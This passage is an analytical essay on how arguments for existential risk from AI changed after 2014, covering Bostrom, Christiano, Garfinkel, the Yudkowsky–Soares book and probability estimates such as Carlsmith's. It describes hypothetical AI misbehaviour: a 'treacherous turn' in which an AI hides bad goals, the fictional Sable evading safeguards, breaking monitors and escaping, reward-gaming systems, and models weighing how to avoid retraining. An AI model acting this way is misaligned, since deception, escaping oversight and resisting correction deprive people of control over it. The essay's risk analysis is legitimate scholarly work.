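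Vinge's position needs a premise that the inventor Ray Kurzweil supplied. Kurzweil argues that each technology eventually levels off but another takes over, so progress as a whole continues exponentially. Recent history gives this some support. Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, recalls that Gary Marcus said deep learning was hitting a wall in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and that similar reports appeared in late 2024, when OpenAI was already turning to reasoning models. Two mistaken reports of a wall don't guarantee that a replacement will always emerge, and Lovely says that nobody knows whether AI will keep getting better or when it will stop. Kurzweil's premise is also only about progress, so it can't save a claim about why people would lose control if that claim has been refuted.

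A simple check is to ask how the defender would have responded to the opposite result. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people reconsidered their timelines after METR's findings about Anthropic. If learning that AI research had sped up made them more worried, learning that it had not should have made them less worried. The size of the change depends on how much of their worry came from that route and whether the same obstacle blocks other routes. Any remaining routes are a good reason to keep the estimate above zero, but they don't justify leaving it unchanged.

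Some defenders address the obstacle directly. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes critics' belief that AI progress has strict "speed limits". If that reply fails, AI Futures Project will have to expect slower progress, even if it can still point to other dangers.

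## How the case for AI risk changed its routes after 2014

In 2014 the most detailed argument that AI could lead to catastrophe depended on a sudden jump in capability. Within five years several prominent people had stopped relying on such a jump but still warned that humanity could lose control of the future. Whether that counts as a scope shift depends on what they replaced the jump with and whether they became less confident without it.

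### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* joins four claims:

1. *Alignment*, which means giving an AI the goals its developers intend, is hard, and an AI with the wrong goals has reason to seek power.
2. Capabilities jump. Somewhere around human level, AI starts improving itself and soon far exceeds people.
3. One system gains a decisive lead, which Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". No rival, company or government can stop it.
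4. That system's goals then settle the future. Since they are probably wrong, an existential catastrophe is likely.

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, concludes that most of this argument depends on the jump in capabilities. Without a jump, as Thorstad also points out, it is harder for one system to dominate the world. Developers can also learn by trial and error, because each system is only slightly stronger than one they have already studied.

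The jump also makes what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn" more plausible, in which an AI with bad goals behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it can win. If capabilities rise gradually, some AIs will presumably attack too early or hide their goals badly, and people will find out. The claim that alignment is hard doesn't depend on a jump, but a hard problem is less likely to kill people if they can work on it in stages.

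### What took the jump's place

Adamczewski found that newer arguments had dropped one or more features of Bostrom's. The people he discusses include Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts.

| Argument | Source of the danger | Needs a jump? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Misaligned AI | Yes | Existential catastrophe is likely |
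| Christiano and Grace | Misaligned AI | No | Human values gradually lose their influence over the future |
| Misuse, war between great powers, competition that erodes values | Mostly people and their incentives | No | Serious harm, rarely existential |

In Christiano's scenario, the danger comes from many AI systems pursuing easily measured goals, rather than from a single bad actor. Suppose a city trains an AI to reduce crime. Reported crimes are easy to count, so the developers reward a lower count, and the AI learns that discouraging reports is easier than preventing crimes. Now suppose that companies, courts and ministries all do something similar, and that AI systems take over more of the work each year. The figures keep improving while people understand less and less of what is happening, until they can no longer control it.

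Christiano's scenario depends on the gap between AI systems and people, while Bostrom's depends on the gap between the leading AI and the next best one. David Sacks's observation that the top models keep overtaking each other is therefore evidence against Bostrom's scenario but has almost no bearing on Christiano's.

Without the jump, it is less clear why people wouldn't correct the trouble as it builds up, while the systems are still weak. A plausible answer is that they may notice the fault but not know how to fix it, and that the systems will be too useful to switch off. That is a premise about institutions and incentives, and it needs a different kind of evidence from the argument about jumps. Adamczewski observed that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones.

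The conclusion changed too. According to Adamczewski, neither Christiano nor Grace seemed to take a position on whether their outcome counted as an "existential risk". The answer depends on whether the term covers permanent disempowerment or only extinction. Anyone who cites Christiano's scenario to support the claim that "AI will probably kill everyone" needs a separate argument that it would lead to extinction.

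### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the classic arguments had problems besides the jump. In a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he complained that the arguments rely on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power", "general intelligence" and "goals", and on toy thought experiments. He wasn't sure that either was strong evidence about real systems.

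Garfinkel points out that the range of tasks an AI system can do, how far ahead it plans and how independently it works can all increase gradually. The first human-level AI, in the sense of a system that can do everything a person can, might already be far better than people at most of it, and might arrive in a world full of other systems that are superhuman in their own ways. Bostrom's scenario, in which one AI suddenly confronts an unprepared world, is hard to even describe in these terms.

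Garfinkel also attacks the inference from "most possible goals would make an AI dangerous" to "the AI we build will probably be dangerous". An aeroplane with twenty windows has 1,048,576 possible arrangements of open and shut windows, and all but one leave a window open, yet nobody expects to fly with a window open. Counting the possibilities predicts very little unless we also know how people choose among them. This is a good objection to the counting argument taken alone, but it doesn't show that AI developers choose well. Choosing well is harder for them than for aircraft designers, who can see whether a window is shut.

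A further objection concerns the classic examples, which suggest that human preferences are too subtle to write down, so a machine will get them wrong. Garfinkel replied that nobody can write down how to recognise a face either, and machines learned to do it from examples. His reply looks stronger now than in 2020, at least as a point about what AI can understand, but it doesn't show that an AI will act on the preferences it understands.

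Garfinkel expected gradual progress to give people time to build institutions and to bring smaller failures before world-ending ones. He did not think this made AI safe, and he pointed to climate change as a problem that people saw coming and still handled badly. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is roughly the kind of smaller failure he described.

He found some of the newer arguments more plausible than Bostrom's, but many had been set out only in a few recent blog posts, and he would not have wanted millions of dollars or large numbers of careers to depend on those alone.

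### Sudden progress and fast progress

Part of the apparent change comes from treating "discontinuous" and "fast" as the same thing. In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Sammy Martin separates the two, calling progress discontinuous if AI's capability or its rate of improvement changes in a sudden step. Progress can be extremely fast without such a step. For example, capability could follow a smooth curve on which the first doubling takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ten doublings would then take just under four years, and the last seven would take less than six months.

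Martin thinks technologies usually improve continuously, because they combine many small inventions and work fairly well without some of them. Early guns, for example, were in some ways worse than crossbows. Martin allows two kinds of exception. A small team can leap ahead when hardly anyone is working on a problem, as with powered flight before the Wright brothers. Progress can also jump when nothing works until every piece is in place, as with the atomic bomb. Plenty of people are working on AI, so someone who predicts a jump has to argue that AI is the second kind of exception.

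Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2008, during an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, that AI improving itself should either peter out or explode, since steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. In the growth model with exponents a and b, where a is the return to research effort and b is how fast ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires a to equal b. Yudkowsky is right that this would be a coincidence. But if a is only slightly greater than b, the model explodes even though its growth rate rises slowly at first. His argument therefore supports explosive growth, but it would need a further premise to support a jump.

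Martin reaches much the same view without the algebra. He quotes Christiano saying that people in AI safety roughly agree that an AI better than people at everything relevant would improve AI very quickly. They disagree about what happens before such an AI exists. If weaker AI speeds up research a little, and slightly better AI speeds it up a little more, the acceleration begins well before human level. Other things being equal, superintelligence then arrives *sooner* than it would with a jump, because the early speedups add up.

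Martin also reads Bostrom's diagram as showing two sudden changes in the rate of progress, one at human level and another when AI does most of the work of improving itself. A sudden change in the rate needn't mean a jump in capability. If Martin's reading is right, later writers gave up somewhat less than Adamczewski's summary suggests.

### Replacement or refinement?

The philosopher William MacAskill found the change worrying. In a podcast interview that Martin quotes, he said that many of the most prominent people were "no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments", and contrasted Bostrom's intelligence explosion in a single system with Christiano's gradual loss of control. If people keep a conclusion after dropping the reasons for it, perhaps those reasons were never what convinced them. And if the old arguments were sound, one would expect researchers to improve them rather than replace them.

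Martin answers that researchers lost some confidence in a discontinuous takeoff but kept most of their other assumptions. Active fields often change their arguments, and discovering a new problem doesn't discredit an old one. Some of the changes since 2014 are clearly refinements. For instance, researchers now distinguish the problem of rewarding the right behaviour from the problem of what goals a system acquires while earning the rewards, which describes Bostrom's first claim in more detail. Christiano's scenario is harder to call a refinement, because a different process leads to a different ending.

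New people have also joined the small community that discussed superintelligence in 2014. Many people outside it already worried about misuse of AI, and it has since grown to include their concerns. A movement's arguments can change this way without any member changing their mind. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* shows how varied the case has become, and critics can't tell which argument to answer. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose own critics tell them their work will destroy the world, complained in November 2025 that there was "no standard argument to respond to". But a scope shift is a fault in one person's reasoning, so a change in a movement's mix of arguments can't prove that anyone has made one.

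A fairer test is whether individual authors who gave up a premise said how confident they still were in the conclusion, and why.

Suppose someone in 2014 puts the chance of a jump in AI capabilities at 80%, and the chance of catastrophe at 70% with a jump and 20% without one. Their overall chance of catastrophe is 60% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). They later cut the chance of a jump to 30%. If nothing else changes, the overall figure falls to 35%. They can stay at 60% only by raising the chance of catastrophe *without* a jump from 20% to about 56%. They may have excellent reasons for raising it, but those reasons are new and should be made clear to readers.

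Garfinkel passes the test. He said that he had once found the classic arguments quite convincing but no longer did, and that he still supported work on AI safety for a separate reason, because the area was neglected and offered plausible ways to help. Christiano does fairly well. According to Rob Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Christiano gave a sudden takeoff a 30% chance in 2018. In 2022 he said that losing a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics might raise that to 50%, and he then lost the bet. Those probabilities are for the premise of a sudden takeoff, but Christiano also described a different outcome from Bostrom's instead of attaching Bostrom's outcome to a new route. For many other people the test gives no result because, as Adamczewski complained, they had never said which argument they relied on.

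### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The dispute came back in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore stop companies from building it.

In a review that *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length, MacAskill says that large, sudden leaps in intelligence now look unlikely. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself to superintelligence almost at once.) He thinks the book he is reviewing goes straight from current models to overwhelming superintelligence and skips the most important period, when people could use each generation of AI to help align the next and would learn what the first superintelligent systems were going to be like. He also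 repeats Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first try that counts with the claim that they can't learn anything useful before that try. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second.

Clara Collier made a similar criticism in *More Was Possible*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, writing that the book's argument depends on today's AI being so unlike "the thing on the other side of FOOM" that current work is irrelevant. Collier later conceded in the comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED* that "FOOM" was the wrong word, but maintained that the argument needs some radical discontinuity.

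Defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replied that the book doesn't rely on foom, a sudden takeoff in AI capabilities. Bensinger, who works at MIRI, says the book isn't about the continuity of takeoff, and that in its main disaster story AI stalls at around human level. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that objecting to the book's reliance on foom "feels like arguing with a phantom". He adds, correctly, that continuous progress so far doesn't rule out an explosion later, and Martin's distinction explains why.

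#### What the book commits its authors to

The story is about Sable, an AI that a fictional company leaves to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out how to evade its safeguards, escapes and eventually takes over the world. Collier reads this as a machine that wakes up with completely new abilities. One defender quoted the book, where Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether Sable's thoughts are unprecedented and reply "Not really", since AI models had considered how to avoid retraining as early as 2024. The defender also compared the three technical advances behind Sable to an ordinary step between generations of models, but admitted that reality would probably be a bit smoother. Another commenter pointed out that Sable's new way of thinking makes it more capable and breaks the company's monitoring tools at the same time, which helps Collier's case.

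So the defenders are right that the text doesn't commit Yudkowsky and Soares to an intelligence explosion. Bensinger expects AI to start speeding up its own progress, but says the story leaves this out partly to show that the argument doesn't depend on it.

They are committed to the claim that there is a threshold at which an AI first becomes able to take over. Bensinger illustrates this with a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but on some day a coup becomes possible, and tests of the general's loyalty before that day may not show what will happen after it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks gradual progress removes the danger by itself.

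The threshold means that people face the decisive test without a full rehearsal, but it doesn't show that they will fail. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise, that whatever developers learn from weaker systems will be insufficient. "Insufficient" is Bensinger's word, and he objects to critics who turn it into "irrelevant". The book supports the premise with cases in which safeguards failed to carry over. In one, a model trained in English to refuse requests for drug recipes gave them out in Portuguese. Bensinger adds that AI assistants weak enough to trust would probably be as stumped as human researchers, or confidently wrong.

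These are real reasons to worry, but the title's claim requires near-certainty. Suppose an author is 95% sure of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence, puts the chance of a jump at 50%, and thinks a jump would certainly be catastrophic. The chance of catastrophe *without* a jump must then be 90%. A record of leaky safeguards doesn't support a figure anywhere near 90%, because developers also repair leaks, and gradual progress gives them more chances to do so. Collier adds that whether an AI can take over depends on how other people and AIs respond as well as on how clever it is. Collier would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high.

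The weaker conclusion requires assuming much less. One commenter argued that MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk produced independently of the book, effectively relies on a very fast takeoff to reach its strong conclusions, and would not have to if it claimed only that AI is extremely dangerous and human survival uncertain. Mowshowitz also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, though he says their argument doesn't rely on it.

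Yudkowsky became more pessimistic as the intelligence explosion became less central to the argument. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky opened a 2022 post by stating that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment. Bensinger quotes a private comment in which Yudkowsky gives a reason for the change. The older worry was a near miss, an AI that shares most human values but lacks one or two. Yudkowsky now thinks current training methods are too crude to get even that close, and will produce goals that match ours in familiar situations but diverge wildly elsewhere. This is also a reply of sorts to Garfinkel's point about learning from examples. The book passes the test on this point because it states the new premise openly, so critics can dispute it, but the evidence for that premise doesn't support so much certainty.

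Some of the arguments were less careful. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who liked much of the book, complained that its defenders kept switching between "X is true" and "X would be true even if AI capabilities increased gradually". Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second, which has a different scope.

Bensinger also read MacAskill's review as making a broader claim than it did. MacAskill had doubted sudden leaps and near-certain doom. Bensinger took him to mean that researchers had alignment more or less in hand and that governments should "sit back and let it happen". MacAskill in fact expects massive acceleration. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, it will pack three to five years of progress into one, and he gives much larger explosions a 10–20% probability. He refers readers to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which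 warns that change will come too fast for human institutions to deliberate at their usual pace. He puts the existential risk from AI between 1% and 10%, and wants the option of slowing development. After Shlegeris and others objected, Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident about MacAskill's beliefs, but he still thought the review would mislead most readers.

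## Probabilities for one route and for any route

An estimate such as MacAskill's 1–10% covers every way AI might cause an existential catastrophe. No single way can be more likely than the total, and the total can stay high even if one of them is ruled out.

Suppose there are three routes to catastrophe, with chances of 5%, 4% and 3%. Suppose also that they are independent, so that learning whether one of them works says nothing about the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus the chance that all three routes fail:

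1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97) = 0.115

If three independent routes to danger have probabilities of 5%, 4% and 3%, the chance of at least one occurring is 1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97), or 11.5%. If a sceptic then proves that the first route is impossible, the chance falls by about two-fifths, to 1 − (0.96 × 0.97), or 6.9%. Someone who concludes that the danger has gone overlooks this remaining risk. A campaigner can make the opposite mistake by describing only the first route and giving its probability as 11.5% instead of 5%.

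### When routes share a precondition

Real routes are rarely independent. Suppose all three need AI that outperforms the best people at work such as research, hacking and strategy, and that the chance of anyone building it is 50%. The routes keep their overall chances of 5%, 4% and 3% if they have chances of 10%, 8% and 6% once such AI exists. The total is then

0.5 × [1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.94)] = 0.111

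This is slightly lower than before because the routes now tend to succeed or fail together. The table shows how different discoveries change the total.

| Discovery | Independent routes | Routes with a shared precondition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| The first route can't work, for reasons of its own | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| The precondition is only half as likely | n/a | 5.5% |
| Nobody will meet the precondition | n/a | 0% |

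Halving the probability of the precondition halves the probability of every route at once, which lowers the total more than refuting the most likely route. The effect on the total therefore depends on why a route fails. The second row applies if self-improvement fails because of a peculiarity of AI research, and one of the last two applies if it fails because AI will never get good enough at anything important. geohot tried to establish the bottom row for AI takeover when he claimed that nobody can take over the world with tokens, whereas Thorstad's doubts about accelerating growth belong mostly in the second.

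### When one route has many steps

Within a single route, by contrast, each additional uncertain step lowers the probability. If a route has six steps and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole route has a chance of 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so it will probably fail even though every step is likely. Refuting any one step removes the whole 26%, unless there is a way around that step.

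The result is also very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. If each step has a probability of 90%, the whole route has a probability of 53%. At 70% per step, that falls to 12%. Two people who differ by twenty points on each step can therefore differ more than fourfold on the conclusion.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that confer power. He gives each premise a percentage probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

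| By 2070 | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
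| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to 5%. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Modest increases in the first five, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would be enough to double the total.

He asks readers not to take the numbers too seriously. Low estimates for all the premises gave a probability of about 1%, and high estimates gave about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

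Carlsmith's estimate covers only power-seeking AI up to 2070. It leaves out people misusing AI and AI that causes a catastrophe without seeking power. Even for power-seeking AI it is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Citing his figure as "the risk from AI" changes its scope, and so does citing it as the chance of extinction, since premise 5 is only about losing power.

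None of the six premises mentions an intelligence explosion. If such an explosion turned out to be impossible, that would probably affect premise 5 most, because slower progress gives people more time to correct failures. Cutting the probability of premise 5 from 40% to 30% would lower the total from 5.1% to 3.9%. A reader might prefer a bigger cut, or might lower premise 1 too, but would need a further argument to bring the total close to zero.

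### Two opposed complaints

Critics of AI risk often complain that its proponents hide a long chain of claims, all of which must be true, inside one smooth story. Eliezer Yudkowsky himself made a general version of this complaint in *Burdensome Details*, where he warns of "futurists spinning unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories", and of people who accept a large package of unsupported claims because a few in the middle sound strong. Carlsmith has a similar doubt about his own argument. It strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

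Proponents have the opposite complaint, that critics chop a claim into stages, give each a moderate probability, multiply, and announce a tiny result. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, identifies three errors that can produce this:

- The critic doesn't update on the earlier stages. Each probability should assume that everything before it has already happened, which may mean imagining a rather different world.
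- The critic overlooks alternatives. If there are several ways to reach a stage, the listed steps aren't all necessary.
- The critic avoids extreme numbers. People prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look improbable.

His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave each 50%, which multiplies to 1.6%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. That gap is stronger evidence against Silver's estimate than Trump's win, since unlikely things do happen. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than Silver thought at the start, and the later figures should have allowed for that. Using 74% for the last two stages combined and keeping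 50% for each of the first four would have raised the original estimate to 4.6%.

Yudkowsky also attacked an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, agreeing that people can misuse the method. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post used the same estimate to explain the first error. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, that would probably be because cryonics had become large and successful, which would make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. The list has around thirty probabilities, so adjusting each one for all the others is daunting.

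Other commenters disliked the name "fallacy" because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics, and the name lets people dismiss an estimate for having stages without finding a mistake in it. One commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled the top forecasters using the method all the time.

The second error Yudkowsky describes is a scope shift applied to probabilities. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of six steps in one route and gets 5% has estimated the probability of that route. Presenting 5% as the chance of *any* AI catastrophe assumes that no other routes are worth counting. The first and third errors, by contrast, make the estimate wrong even for the route it describes.

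Carlsmith's calculation is open to both complaints, and he discusses both. Five of his six probabilities lie between 40% and 80%, which could reflect either the third error or honest uncertainty. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is fairly weak, since he was already used to thinking about six premises and tried to keep his probabilities consistent. He also points out that using fewer premises can hide a conjunction, so the shorter version isn't necessarily more reliable.

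### How detail makes an event seem likelier

Psychologists have studied both habits behind these complaints. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named the *conjunction fallacy*, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, to 142 students and asked which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable. Yet 85% of the students chose it. They seem to have judged by resemblance, since the description fits a feminist much better than a bank teller.

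Adding a possible cause can make a future event seem more likely, much as resemblance does in the Linda problem. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% with the invasion added, more than three times as high even though the second event is narrower. Students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

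Each person in these two studies saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Training in statistics reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that estimating risks by telling scenarios favours an outcome that follows from one chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. A disaster that could happen by any of several unlikely routes is an outcome of the second kind.

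### How a list raises the total

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Listing the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking it, raises the event's judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

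*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read a short case about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors divided 100% between two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses added, including appendicitis. The three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together covered exactly what "none of the above" had covered in the short list, but they received 69%.

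In a second test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man who had had a heart attack: dying in hospital, leaving hospital but dying within a year, living for one to ten years, or living longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked students about only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the estimates added up to 99%. So people neglect possibilities that nobody has spelled out, rather than simply exaggerating whatever they are asked about.

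In the conjunction fallacy, adding an earthquake to a flood makes the event narrower, so a higher estimate must be a mistake. Unpacking differs in a way that matters for AI, because listing the diagnoses doesn't change the event. The higher estimate may be better if the list reminded doctors of something they had forgotten, but it may also be worse, as the 164% total shows.

### What happens when someone tells a vivid AI story

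*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. The conjunction fallacy predicts that people who hear this story will give it a higher probability than other people give to the plain statement "AI will take over the world", although the story describes only one way that could happen.

Support theory predicts that naming misuse, power-seeking systems and swarms will raise people's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI in general, and that naming ways to avoid catastrophe, such as a ban, a technical fix or a stall in progress, will lower it. A critic's list of six stages may also lower the estimate, because it shows the audience six points at which the disaster could fail to happen. The theory also suggests why refuting a single route can be so persuasive. An audience that has heard only the Sable story will probably give too little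 weight to the routes nobody mentioned, so it may have almost no worry left once someone discredits that story.

No published experiment appears to have tested these predictions on AI risk. A survey of AI researchers got different answers from different wordings, but it wasn't designed to separate these effects. The closest experiments are in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025), which studied 2,072 people. Participants divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters, to minimise the chance that any of the disasters occurred. As with several independent routes to danger, the chance of surviving them all is found by multiplying the chances of surviving each. Surprisingly, raising the chance of surviving one disaster from 4% to 9% therefore helps more than raising the chance of surviving another from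 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is 3.6% and 4% × 80% is 3.2%. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters they were least likely to survive. But the researchers supplied the probabilities, so the results can't show how a story would change people's estimates of them.

Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by asking separate groups for the chance of an AI catastrophe after giving them no story, one detailed story, a list of routes, or a list of routes and safeguards. They could then refute the same route for everyone and ask again. If people who had heard only one story lowered their estimates much more than those who had seen a list, that would be evidence that audiences treat an argument against one route as an argument against AI risk in general, even when the sceptic doesn't.

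## What argument maps and debate transcripts show

Refuting recursive self-improvement could defeat the whole case for AI risk or barely weaken it, depending on the role self-improvement plays in the argument. Several researchers have mapped the argument by hand, and they give self-improvement different roles.

### Where hand-made maps put self-improvement

The simplest map, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Katja Grace's outline for AI Impacts has three: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and systems with such goals could take control of the future.

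*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises the most detailed map, a diagram of the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they affect one another. One part, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, deals with how quickly AI might improve. The table compares these three maps with two mentioned earlier.

| Map | Place of self-improvement | What remains without it |
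|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and colleagues | One of three reasons to doubt that AI will stall | Huge numbers of human-level AIs, and evidence from scaling |
| AI Impacts | One way for AI to gain the power to destroy humanity quickly | Other quick ways, and a gradual gain in power |
| Bales and colleagues | An argument of its own | The argument about power-seeking |
| Swoboda and colleagues | A step in the argument about AI with bad goals | Accidents and misuse |
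| *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* | One influence on the speed of progress | Sudden jumps from other causes, and very fast steady growth |

Cappelen and colleagues argue by listing the ways humanity might survive. AI progress could stall for technical reasons, people could ban it, powerful AI could have harmless goals, or people could reliably detect and disable AI with harmful ones. Any one of these would be enough. They cite self-improvement as a reason to doubt that progress will stall for technical reasons. Without it, they could still point to what they call "supernumerosity", in which millions of human-level AIs run much of the economy and many weapons systems. They would also have the evidence from scaling, but that mainly suggests that human-level AI is coming, so the claim that AI could destroy humanity would rest largely on the number of AIs.

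Suppose that losing self-improvement raised the chance of a permanent stall from 20% to 40% and changed nothing else. The chance of avoiding a stall would drop from 80% to 60%, so the overall risk would fall by a quarter. A sceptic would also find a stall hard to establish, because Cappelen and colleagues count one only if AI stays too weak over the next few thousand years to destroy humanity, either by itself or in the hands of terrorists.

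Grace doubts that self-improvement contributes much. Feedback loops can run at very different speeds, and technology already helps to improve technology without explosive growth. Someone who is confident of disaster because of a feedback loop therefore needs evidence that the loop is fast.

But the gradual route also has problems. Grace argues that people owe their power mostly to knowledge and institutions built up over generations, not to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person might likewise gain little power from its intelligence alone, particularly if its owners keep whatever it earns.

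She also tries replacing "AI" with "corporations" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours, gather power and can do things that no individual can, yet few people expect them to end humanity. This objection is harder to answer if the argument leaves out self-improvement, because an intelligence explosion is one of the clearest differences between an AI and a corporation.

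Bales and colleagues connect the arguments about power-seeking and an intelligence explosion in two ways. An AI that wants power might improve itself and set off an explosion, or people trying to build better AI might set one off and create a system that wants power. Even if neither happens, AI systems could still gain power because there are so many of them or because people hand it over, for instance by giving them control of military drones.

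They also point out that the argument for an explosion applies not just to "intelligence" but to any ability that amplifies itself, and to any ability that rises along with one that does. If skill at designing AI systems amplifies itself, and scientific ability rises with it, both could explode. Stating the argument this way makes explicit the premise that the second ability rises with the first, which is much the same premise that Patel defends and Salvaggio doubts.

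Swoboda and colleagues give self-improvement a larger role. In their summary of how AI with bad goals could escape control, an intelligence explosion is a middle step, and the last step assumes that it has happened. Someone who learned the argument from that summary could reasonably think that refuting self-improvement also refutes the argument about rogue AI, though someone who learned it from Bales and colleagues would not. Some sceptics who seem to shift scope may therefore be answering the version of the argument they learned.

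### What happens in the largest map

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* begins with high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant mental work or quickly learn to do it. The diagram allows for an explosion driven by software if three conditions hold:

- Further gains in intelligence don't get harder too quickly.
- No limit lies just above human level.
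- Progress depends mainly on intelligence, and not on physical processes that nobody can speed up.

An explosion could also come from hardware, without any individual system having to become much cleverer. AI systems would design better chips, more AI systems would run on those chips, and together they would design chips even faster.

Removing the intelligence explosion from this map doesn't produce a slow or safe future. A separate part of the diagram covers sudden jumps without self-improvement. For example, a computer simulation of a whole human brain might do very little until the last piece is in place. Even with neither a jump nor an explosion, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes that economic growth will move to a new, faster rate. It bases its estimate of that rate largely on the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, which alone suggest an economy that doubles every few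 days or weeks. Two past transitions are limited evidence for such a forecast, and the project adjusts it for other evidence.

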